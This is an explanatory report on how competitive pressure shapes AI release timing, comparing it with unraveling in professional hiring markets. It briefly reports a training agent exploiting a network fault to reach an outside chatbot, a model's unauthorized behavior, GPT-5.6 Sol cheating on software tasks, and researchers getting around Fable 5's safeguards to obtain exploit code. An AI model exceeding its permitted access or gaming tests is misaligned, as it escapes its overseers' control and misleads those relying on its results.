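# Removing time pressure from high-stakes AI deployment decisions through market and institutional design

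## Background: deciding when to release an AI model

Companies that build advanced AI models must decide how long to test each new model before releasing it. The choice is hardest for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest current level of general capability, because nobody has yet seen how a system that capable behaves. Testers can keep finding problems long after training ends. Another week of testing may reveal a way for criminals to misuse the model, a tendency to take actions nobody asked for, or nothing. But the developer loses money during that week, and perhaps its place among its competitors. A developer's cost of delay is what it loses by releasing a model later than it could have.

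OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this choice on September 28, 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual conference for software developers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but the Otago Daily Times called it a cancellation in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

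In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, drawing on the same report, says testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester told the Financial Times that this was the time to be more cautious.

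### Where a developer can wait

Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, by selected customers or within the company that built it. It therefore starts well before a public launch, and a developer can delay at several points to gain time.

The earliest decisions come during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, regardless of the company's later plans for it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published later, on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, goes further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement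 learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. One reason was an incident on September 20, when an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

Internal use comes next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in isolation. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Internal deployment also shows the company things it cannot learn from isolated tests, which it uses in deciding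 about release. AI now does part of the work of building the next generation of AI, so a developer that keeps a new model from its own engineers slows its own research, an effect outsiders easily overlook.

In a limited release, selected customers get the model before everyone else. Shopify, Zoom, the legal AI company Harvey and others tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks before OpenAI launched it in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A developer can also select early users in order to protect the public. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

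*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Mozilla case and models such head starts mathematically. A defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit, and can get one by studying the patch. If both receive a new AI model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. If neither receives it, nothing changes. Only early access for the defender reduces the attacker's advantage. In the paper's framework, the developer chooses the length of head start that best balances the defender's gain against the developer's losses from delay. Early access came out best across the range of capabilities tested, but those capabilities were forecasts by a panel of language models. The framework also has only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility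 that a rival releases an equally strong model during the head start, which the attacker could then use.

General release is the last decision point. The model immediately reaches more users and a wider variety of them, including some who intend harm, and the developer relies more on catching misuse after it happens.

The company makes most of these decisions. At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Other developers have written policies too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists shared features that include a timetable for tests (during training, before deployment and after it) and conditions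 under which the company would halt development. Companies set these limits on themselves and can usually relax them later.

The stage at which a delay applies matters a good deal, and public accounts are often vague about it. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a six-week delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a delay to the public release of the company's latest model, with limits on employees' use of it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote for the Associated Press that the company was delaying training by at least six weeks. A delay before release keeps a finished model from the public, though the company's staff may still use it. A delay in training postpones the model itself and any research the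 company would have done with it. Amodei wrote of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", so Anthropic has evidently waited at more than one stage.

### Three reasons to hurry

The most obvious reason to release a model soon is that it is useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argues for slowing down, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, every month of waiting harms some people, and no arrangement among developers removes that harm. A limited release can reduce it by serving the people with the most to gain before the wider launch.

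A developer may also hurry to release a model before a rival does. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 model topped industry rankings. Sun (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, relayed a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 forward to December 9 from later in the month. An OpenAI executive disputed the link, telling Fortune that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that the model had been in the works for many months. Both accounts could be true, since a company can work on a model for many months and still bring its launch forward, and motives are hard to establish from outside. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's written rules allow it to adjust its safety requirements if another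 developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much of AI developers' hurry comes from their rivals. In its model, three developers each choose how much computing power to put into research. Going faster brings rewards sooner and improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out everyone's stake. Gan measures that danger as a running total of hazard, which reaches 1.39 (a 75 percent chance of catastrophe) if all three race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total by about 0.083.

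Ordinary impatience cannot explain why a developer would refuse such a bargain. Gan sets impatience at 0.25 percent a month. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it demands three times as much safety, or 0.0075, in return for a month's delay. Only a motive about eleven times as strong would explain the observed refusal, and in the model that motive can come only from competition with rivals.

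Nobody observed the refusal, which is the weak point. Gan assumed how fast developers race and then fitted the strength of the contest to match, so the result shows what must be true if they race that fast. The developers' payoffs also exclude customers' benefits, so the comparison leaves out the product's usefulness. A more robust lesson is that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because when one slows down, its rivals slow down only partway.

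Deadlines set outside the testing process can also put pressure on a release decision. A conference can set one, though OpenAI let that date pass without its new model. A stock market listing can set another, because a company courting investors has reason to show them a new product on schedule. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Axios). Delaying the listing removed one date by which a model might have had to be ready, though it did not make any model safer.

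It helps to keep these reasons apart because a change of rules can remove two of them, rivalry and deadlines, without giving up anything users value, while developers must still weigh a model's usefulness. Suppose that every leading developer had to wait the same six weeks. Users would go without the new models for that time, but no developer would fall behind another, so the fear of a rival's head start would lose most of its force. A rule can sometimes remove the reward for arriving first without ordering anyone to wait. A developer could then still release at once if users' need were great enough to justify the remaining risk. Moving an arbitrary deadline likewise removes pressure while leaving the developer free to release at once.

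### What economists learned from hiring

Economists have seen a similar problem in the hiring of young professionals. *Market Culture* (Niederle and Roth, 2009) describes how American hospitals recruited gastroenterologists. Fellowship programs were making offers two years before the job began, when candidates were still in their general training in internal medicine and had shown little of what they could do. Many of these were exploding offers, which lapse unless the candidate accepts almost at once, before there is time to compare others. With an open offer, by contrast, the candidate can wait to hear from other employers before deciding.

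Many program directors would have liked to hire later, when they would have known more about the candidates and could have chosen in a thick market, one in which many employers and candidates are available at the same time. But a director who waited alone could find that competitors had already signed the best people. Economists use the term unraveling for this shift of transactions to earlier and earlier dates, before the information needed for good decisions exists.

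Unraveling is partly driven by preemption, which means acting early to take an advantage that a rival would otherwise take. Niederle and Roth explain that it can start with just a few candidates who are willing to accept early offers, because weaker employers can gain by making them. Stronger employers then fear losing people they would have wanted later, so they make early offers too, some of them to candidates they would not otherwise have chosen yet. This takes more candidates off the market and gives the remaining employers even less reason to wait. Each employer responds sensibly to what the others do, but together they end up hiring people they know too little about.

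A developer that releases a model before its tests are complete may be in much the same position. It acts without information it could have had by waiting, because someone else might have acted first.

The gastroenterologists' professional organizations could not solve this by urging patience, because the directors already agreed that hiring later would be better. They needed policies that would, as Niederle and Roth put it, "make it safe for employers to wait". Market design is the branch of economics that develops rules for how people deal with one another, so that sensible behavior is also safe for each of them. For example, if candidates may hold every offer they receive, an early offer no longer commits them, and an employer gains little by making one. The gastroenterologists later organized a clearinghouse, a central body that collects preferences from candidates and employers and matches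 the two sides on one date.

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI laboratories endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In October, OpenAI called for both joint action by the laboratories and government measures that "shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

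Proposals for reducing what a developer loses by delaying come in three kinds. A compensation commitment is a binding promise, made in advance, to cover part of that loss. Coordinated timing places several developers under a common date, waiting period or limit on pace. A conditional pause commits a developer to stop training or deployment if a stated event occurs, or if its rivals stop too. All three must also deal with outsiders, the developers that no agreement binds and that may gain while its members wait. As in the program directors' case, the problem is to find rules that would let a developer wait without losing out.

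## What a delay costs an AI developer

A rule that makes waiting safe has to cover most of what a developer would lose by waiting. The developer immediately loses sales of the new model and the use of computing capacity it has already paid for. Customers may settle on a competitor, investors may lose patience, and researchers may leave. The developer also learns less, because some faults appear only when many people use a model. Companies tend to say these losses are large without giving figures, but two government interventions in the summer of 2026 provide a partial check on that claim.

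### Two delays in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released one model in two versions on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on June 26 roughly 100 companies and federal agencies got permission to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

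OpenAI's delay was milder. On June 26 it opened its new model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 government-approved organizations and held back the wider release at the government's request. The general release came 13 days later, on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

Hammond (2026), in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Before the order, the company had reportedly projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, cited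 by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sales might have been higher without the order, but the damage was clearly not severe.

Anthropic has not published how much it lost, but the July figures allow a rough estimate. Sales of $65 billion a year come to about $178 million a day. Ramp, a payments company that tracks American businesses' spending on AI, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Fable 5 made up 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. If that share held for all customers, Fable 5 earned about $20 million a day, and 19 days without it cost Anthropic about $390 million, or 3 percent of the quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, since many customers would have used Anthropic's cheaper Opus models instead.

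OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by 35 percent between the start of July and late August, to just over $40 billion, and Hammond's sources said the launch of GPT-5.6 had boosted the company's performance. If the model caused the whole rise and would have gone on general sale 13 days sooner without the delay, the delay had cost OpenAI about $370 million in revenue by late August.

Both estimates probably understate what a developer would lose by waiting alone. While Fable 5 was off the market, Anthropic's main competitor was holding back its own best model, so customers had no stronger alternative to move to. Predictions at the time were more pessimistic. Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) reported an analyst's warning that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of similarly losing billions, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. Anthropic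 told investors that such orders could do "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Ball's argument about the first few months

Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer, gave a reason to expect much larger losses. He argued that developers recoup "a significant fraction" of a model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before it falls behind the frontier, competitors match it, and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on June 26 (Willison (2026)). Ball had an interest in the matter because he took a job at OpenAI around that time, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* records.

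Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Running its models for customers cost only $2.4 billion, so most of the revenue lost to a delay could have gone toward research bills or profit. Delaying a launch also saves none of the research money, which a developer spends several months before release, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

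If the window lasts three months (13 weeks), a one-week delay uses up about 8 percent of it and a six-week delay uses up nearly half. This holds only if the window closes on a fixed date, when a rival's next model arrives. If the rival also has to wait six weeks, the window opens and closes six weeks later and stays the same length. Ball's argument is therefore strongest for a developer that waits alone. If all developers waited, they would mainly receive the same revenue later, though they would still have bills to pay in the meantime.

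Leads over the closest competitors were short in 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on October 28, when only selected users had access to the model. On November 18, it ranked Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Cheaper competitors took longer to catch up. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026).

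The claim that a model earns most while it leads is less well supported. In August Ramp still rated Fable 5 the most capable model on the market, yet it made up only 6 percent of the tokens (the units of text developers bill for) that businesses bought from Anthropic. Businesses spent far more on its predecessor. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026), a post about Hammond's article, gives Ramp's July breakdown by model, with Opus 4.8 at 28.0 percent and Fable 5 at 8.0 percent. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and older models could do most of the work that businesses needed.

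GPT-5.6 fits Ball's account better. Sol brought in 23 percent of what businesses spent on OpenAI's models in July, its first month on general sale. The evidence on margins is also mixed. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed a decrease of about $600 million between the second and third quarters to discounts and to price cuts that came with new models, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. A proper test would compare each model's monthly revenue since release with its training cost, but developers do not publish those figures.

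### Computing capacity and customers

A developer books computing capacity years ahead, before it knows which models it will have for sale. Anthropic's filing of October 26 listed commitments of as much as $750 billion, including chip leases, and the amended filing a week later put total committed spending at about $895.4 billion. The company owes much of this even if its customers use little of the capacity. Ball made the related point about restricted releases that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred approved companies.

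While a model waits for release, its developer can use the same chips to run older models or train new ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had too little capacity and bought more on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its long-term deals. Under those conditions, a delay frees machines that the company would otherwise have to rent at a high price. Idle capacity would become costly if demand fell or if a developer had built a data center for one particular model, but there is no documented case of this from either delay in the summer of 2026.

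Losing customers is a more plausible worry. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, which is why, as Kahn describes, the company has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts. The revenue lost when a customer leaves can also grow over time. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that Anthropic's existing customers spend 40 percent more each year. At that rate, a customer who leaves while spending $1 million a year would have been spending nearly $2 million a year two years later.

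Ramp's data show no large loss of Anthropic customers after the June withdrawal. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts it at 43.8 percent in August. These figures count customers, so they would not show whether a business kept its subscription but moved most of its work elsewhere.

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply later in the summer. Blodget (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that its monthly revenue barely rose from July to September. Both models were available again by then, so the withdrawal is at most an indirect cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points instead to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use, and to Fable 5's rules on keeping customers' data. Those rules had already put off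 Microsoft, which had removed Fable 5 from its internal list of models by June 10, before the government stepped in (InfoQ, 2026). Stronger competition over those three months appears to have hurt Anthropic more than losing its best model for 19 days.

### Pressure from investors

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Investors have already reacted to disappointing growth. Shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 15 percent on October 14, the day Anthropic disclosed slower third-quarter growth, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. High US inflation figures came out the same day, so Anthropic's results explain only part of the fall.

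OpenAI may have been trying to escape this pressure when it decided in September not to go public that year, but it also had good commercial reasons to wait. Altman thought it would do its safety work better as a private company, according to Berkowitz, and that may have been the deciding factor. But OpenAI had been considering a delay since June. Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance* relays reports that SpaceX's turbulent first weeks of trading had unsettled OpenAI's advisers, and that OpenAI's finance chief wanted to wait in order to manage spending and computing commitments.

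OpenAI also faced investors' expectations, even though it had stayed private. It told investors that its annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. The market had expected nearly $70 billion, and 吕 describes a fall in related shares after the news. A private company has no daily share price to defend, but it still has to raise money from people who watch the same numbers.

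Anthropic went ahead with its offering and priced its shares on November 18. Its legal form leaves it some room to put safety first. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The founders and a trust control most votes, so outside shareholders cannot force a launch, though they can sell their shares. Amodei announced the six-week delay on November 30, so a newly listed company can evidently make its shareholders wait. But Anthropic had raised the money by then, and nobody knows whether it would have announced the delay two weeks before the sale.

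FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts made before and after the government's June order, which gives further, indirect evidence of investors' reactions. The estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 percent. The central estimate of the company's value hardly moved, but the pessimistic estimate, with a one-in-ten chance of a lower value, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of the decline reversed once the government lifted the order. Investors had reason to fear a long or repeated interruption, so a delay with a known end date should worry them less.

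### Researchers and lessons from use

Researchers want to work on the best models, so a developer that falls behind may lose them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Alphabet's shares fell in the summer of 2026 after prominent researchers announced that they were leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving too fast can also drive people away. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the dangers of AI, shortly before the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown. Neither case involved a delayed release, so the effect of a delay on staff retention remains a guess.

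Developers can discover flaws in a model's safeguards by releasing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Within three days of the launch, the government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also says its weaker models could do everything in the report, so the flaw may have been minor. A limited release can reveal some flaws earlier, but a few dozen approved organizations will try fewer things than the public would.

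### Whether hurry has shortened testing

The Financial Times reported that testing time at OpenAI fell from months to days between 2023 and 2025. These are still the clearest figures on testing time. Comparable figures for 2026 models are hard to find, and the evidence for that year is indirect.

In both summer cases, extra time led to changes. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after a back-and-forth with the government, and Anthropic produced its new classifier in less than three weeks. Both companies had been ready to sell their models without this work. That suggests their original schedules were too short, though a company negotiating with a government may also make changes that do little for safety. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

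The Center for AI Safety reports that METR, an outside tester, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setting. A longer schedule might have given OpenAI time to reduce the cheating, but the finding does not show that anyone cut the testing short.

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic tried to gain time by moving staff from other teams and doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. More staff can speed up work that divides easily, such as building classifiers, but help less with faults that emerge only after long use.

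### What users lose

Delays also hurt users. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026, found that 11 percent were late or missing in the European Union and 7 percent in the United Kingdom, mostly because of regulation. Europeans could not use the web version of Claude 3 Opus for 71 days while it was the top-ranked model, though software developers in Europe could use the model from the start. The study measures how long people waited but not what they missed as a result.

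Customers with the hardest work can lose a lot when they lose access to a model. Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of tasks modeled on real freelance work, and Opus 4.8 completed about half as many, so a customer who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 and fell back on Opus 4.8 could expect a similar drop on such projects. But most businesses bought little of Fable 5 even when it was available, so the loss mainly affected a minority with demanding tasks.

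Cybersecurity teams were probably in that minority. By late May, partners using an earlier Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, or over 2,000 a week, according to InfoQ. Teams did not necessarily miss that many during the two weeks without Mythos 5, since some may have kept using the earlier model. Finding a vulnerability also protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, a week's delay for these teams harms the public more than the same delay for an office worker drafting reports, and the developer's revenue does not reflect the difference.

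## How hiring markets came to deal too early

Employers who wait also risk losing candidates to rivals. Roth and Xing, in *Jumping the Gun* (1994), described this problem in several dozen markets in the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan. Most were markets for newly qualified professionals, where unraveling is easy to see. An employer can sign a contract with a student at any time, but the student cannot start work before graduating, so the gap between signing and graduation shows how early hiring has become. In several markets that gap grew to two years.

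Roth and Xing chose markets that had had trouble with timing, so their collection is good evidence of how unraveling happens but not of how often. In some markets, hiring doesn't move earlier even when employers press for quick answers. Niederle and Roth point out that many economics departments give new PhDs little time to consider an offer, yet most of that market has opened at the same winter meetings for many years.

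### How the rush builds

A new market is usually small, and nobody thinks much about timing. As it grows, a few employers make offers somewhat before the customary date, and some students accept. Employers who wait for that date lose people they wanted, so they start earlier the next year.

As offers come earlier, employers also give students less time to answer. A student can hold an open offer while looking for something better, so employers start to demand an answer within days, then hours. Trade journals publish many appeals to wait, or at least to start no earlier than last year. Toward the end, the shift to earlier dates can speed up quite suddenly, until employers are choosing among students whose records hardly differ yet. By then there is no common time for offers, and neither side can compare many alternatives. Roth and Xing found that this process took more than 50 years in some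 markets and fewer than 10 in others.

In the 1950s, federal judges in the United States hired law clerks, who assist them, at the end of the students' third and last year of law school. By the late 1980s, many judges were making offers in February and March of the second year, and some in January. "Exploding offers" had once lapsed after an hour or so, but now students had to accept them before hanging up the telephone. Some students tried to gain time by not answering their calls.

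The judges knew that hiring early meant choosing with less information about the students. Alex Kozinski, an appeals court judge in the western United States, wrote that he would have liked to see all six semesters of a student's grades before choosing, along with their published work and their results in mock trials. He still opposed the proposed reforms. He argued that judges in prestigious courts would attract the best students whatever the date, and that early offers were "a very important bargaining tool" for other judges.

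In Japan, large companies competed in the same way for graduates of the elite universities. People called it *aota-gai*, harvesting rice while it is still green, and by 1970 a newspaper was using the term *sanae-gai*, harvesting newly planted rice. Some companies went beyond short deadlines and physically kept students from attending interviews elsewhere. In 1988 the employers' federation opened a telephone line for these students and received 530 calls, which named 157 companies.

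College football is unusual because the public can see the information that bowls give up by signing teams early. Bowls are businesses that each stage a single game between two invited teams after the regular season, and the most attractive game is one between the two best teams. Sportswriters and coaches rank the teams every week, so anyone can see how a team's standing changes after a bowl has signed it. In the 1990 season, the sport's governing body forbade agreements before November 24, but on November 11 the Orange Bowl informally signed Notre Dame, then ranked first, and the Sugar Bowl signed Virginia, which had lost only one game. Both teams had four games left. Notre Dame lost one of them and finished the regular season ranked fifth, while Virginia lost two and dropped out of the sportswriters' top 25. The two teams that finished first and second, Colorado and Georgia Tech, never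 played each other, and the two main polls named different champions.

### Why both sides agree to it

An early deal needs an employer who wants to make an early offer and a candidate who wants to accept it. Economists have several explanations for why both exist, and these lead to different predictions about what would stop unraveling.

Early deals may arise because the market works badly at its proper date. It may regularly produce unstable outcomes, in which a hospital and a doctor who were not matched would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. A pair who can see this coming will do better to agree beforehand. A shortage of time can have a similar effect. If employers have many offers to make and only a day to make them in, some will start early for fear of ending up with nobody. If these were the only causes, a final market with enough time and stable results would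 end early deals.

Roth and Xing proved that instability is neither necessary nor sufficient for unraveling. In their mathematical model, some participants deal early even though the final market always produces stable results. Law firms in Toronto behaved similarly. From 1986 they used a central matching procedure designed to give stable results, but the larger firms came to choose many of their future trainees halfway through the second year of law school, when they hired students for the summer.

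Roth and Xing attribute early dealing to competition under uncertainty. Weaker employers gain by moving first because they have a chance of signing a future star only while nobody knows who the stars are, and stronger employers then follow. Students who expect good employers to fill their places before the customary date have reason to accept an early offer, even from an employer they would otherwise have turned down. If this explanation is right, less popular employers should start the rush and stronger ones should follow, and each side should have a narrower choice in the early market.

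Li and Rosen (1998), in *Unraveling in Matching Markets*, see early contracts as a kind of insurance. In a made-up example, a student will turn out to be worth either $60,000 or $100,000 a year to employers, with equal chances, and competition at graduation will push the salary up to that value. Since nobody sells insurance against a disappointing final year, a cautious student may be glad to sign early for $75,000 a year. An employer who makes many such deals gains an average of $5,000 a year on each. The drawback is that some students end up at firms where they are less useful than they would have been elsewhere.

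Li and Rosen's model predicts more early contracts when there are few applicants, when few of them are promising, and when applicants differ widely. In the model, a ban on early contracts hurts firms and helps the less promising applicants. In Roth and Xing's account, by contrast, many employers would welcome a ban that also bound their rivals, as the directors who hired gastroenterologists said they would.

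In the insurance model, if firms can buy their way out of early contracts that turn out badly, the mismatches disappear, but the more promising applicants always sign early, according to *Unraveling in Matching Markets*. In the working paper *Unraveling in Assignment Markets*, early signing did not always happen when firms had to stand by their contracts. Letting firms out of early contracts therefore makes those contracts safer for them and so more common. Niederle and Roth later tested whether letting applicants out would have the same effect.

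### Why competitive pay did not stop it

Employers compete by making earlier offers even when they are free to compete on pay. Large American law firms could set their own salaries, but their hiring unraveled even further than that of judges, who cannot bargain over clerks' pay because the government sets it.

These firms competed hard on salaries. In 1968 starting pay at the largest Wall Street firms rose 58 percent, from $9,500 to $15,000, and in 1986 it rose by about a quarter. By 1990 the median starting salary at the largest New York firms was $83,000, and the middle half of salaries lay within a range of only $1,000. Over the same decades hiring moved earlier, from graduation to the summer after the second year of law school, and then to the summer after the first. By the mid-1980s some firms were offering summer jobs to people who had not yet started law school. Summer jobs usually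 led to permanent ones. In a survey of the summer of 1982, 90 percent of the students at the largest New York firms received permanent offers.

Roth and Xing showed in their model that unraveling can occur even when employers and workers bargain freely over pay and the final market works well. Employer and worker set the salary between themselves, but much of the harm from an early deal falls on others. When a firm signs a student early, every other employer loses the chance to hire that student later, and every other student has one fewer position to compete for. Neither the firm nor the student compensates them. A firm that bids before its rivals may also hire the student for less than it would in open competition.

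Money could add to the time pressure. The law schools' placement association required firms to leave offers open for at least two weeks. Some firms complied but added a signing bonus that students received only if they accepted much sooner. Business school students received offers with salaries that fell each day they waited. Football bowls also competed on pay, and the Orange Bowl paid each team $4.2 million in the 1989–1990 season, but its organizers still chose their teams early.

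Early contracts also committed firms before they knew how many people they would need. In the recession of the early 1990s, some law firms withdrew offers that students had accepted more than a year earlier.

### What early dealing cost

The harm is hard to measure because nobody can say how much better a hospital would have treated its patients with a different doctor. Two studies, however, used countable outcomes.

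Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*, studied where gastroenterologists trained. A clearinghouse organized this market from 1986 to 1996 and then collapsed. Hiring was late while the clearinghouse operated and early and scattered before and after, so the economists could compare the two. They counted, in records of 9,180 doctors, how many moved to a different hospital for their specialist fellowship after their general training.

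The share of doctors who changed hospitals was about 8 percentage points higher in the clearinghouse years than before, and it fell by about 7 points after the clearinghouse collapsed. When hiring was early, more programs filled their places with doctors from their own hospital. Moves to another city and another state also became more common under the clearinghouse, by about 6 and 4 points. After the collapse, moves between cities fell by 3 points, which could be chance, and moves between states did not change. The comparison with the years before the clearinghouse is stronger, because the data covered only three years after the collapse.

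The explanation is unlikely to be that the doctors entering the specialty in those years were more willing to move. The economists checked how often the American-trained doctors among them had changed cities between medical school and general training. That figure rose slightly over the whole period and did not drop when the clearinghouse collapsed.

Fewer moves are not harmful in themselves, since a hospital may know its own trainees best. But hospitals and doctors matched locally less often under the clearinghouse, even though they were free to do so, which suggests that many of the later local matches were second-best. Pay did not seem to depend on whether a specialty used a clearinghouse.

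These findings count against the insurance theory as a full explanation. In the models that treat early contracts as insurance, the market moves earlier but stays as competitive and as wide, whereas the gastroenterologists' market became narrower. The collapse of the clearinghouse fits better with Li and Rosen's model, which predicts early contracts when applicants are scarce. In 1993 there were 642 applicants for 399 positions. In 1996, after the specialty had announced cuts in training places and added a year to the program, there were 277 applicants for 298 positions, and programs began to hire before the match. But fear of rivals would produce the same rush, so the collapse does not distinguish between the two theories.

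Football gives a more direct measure, because a better match-up draws more viewers. Fréchette, Roth and Ünver (2007), in *Unraveling Yields Inefficient Matchings*, first worked out how much information the bowls gave up by choosing early. They took the two top-ranked teams at several points in each season from 1977 to 2005 and checked whether the same two were still on top at the end:

| Time before the end of the regular season | Seasons in which the top two stayed the top two |
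| --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 34 percent |
| 3 weeks | 31 percent |
| 2 weeks | 59 percent |
| 1 week | 69 percent |

Bowl organizers who thought they had arranged a championship game three or four weeks early would therefore be wrong about two times in three. From 1992, groups of bowls and teams reorganized so that they could choose after the regular season. In the 15 seasons before that, long-term contracts between bowls and groups of teams would have allowed the top two teams to meet ten times, but they met only four times. The economists attribute the other six cases to early choice. In the 14 seasons from 1992 on, such a game was possible eight times and took place each time.

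Fréchette and his co-authors' main estimate was that replacing a game between the first- and third-ranked teams with one between the first and second raised its television audience by about 42 percent of a major bowl's average. Other versions put the bonus for a championship game as much as a third lower. They also estimated that the four main bowls of 1991 would have drawn about 15 percent more viewers on average with the kind of match-ups that the later system produced. Better timing accounts for only part of that gain, because the reorganization also freed several champions from contracts that tied them to a particular bowl. That change would have improved the games even if the bowls had always chosen late.

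### An experiment with three sets of rules

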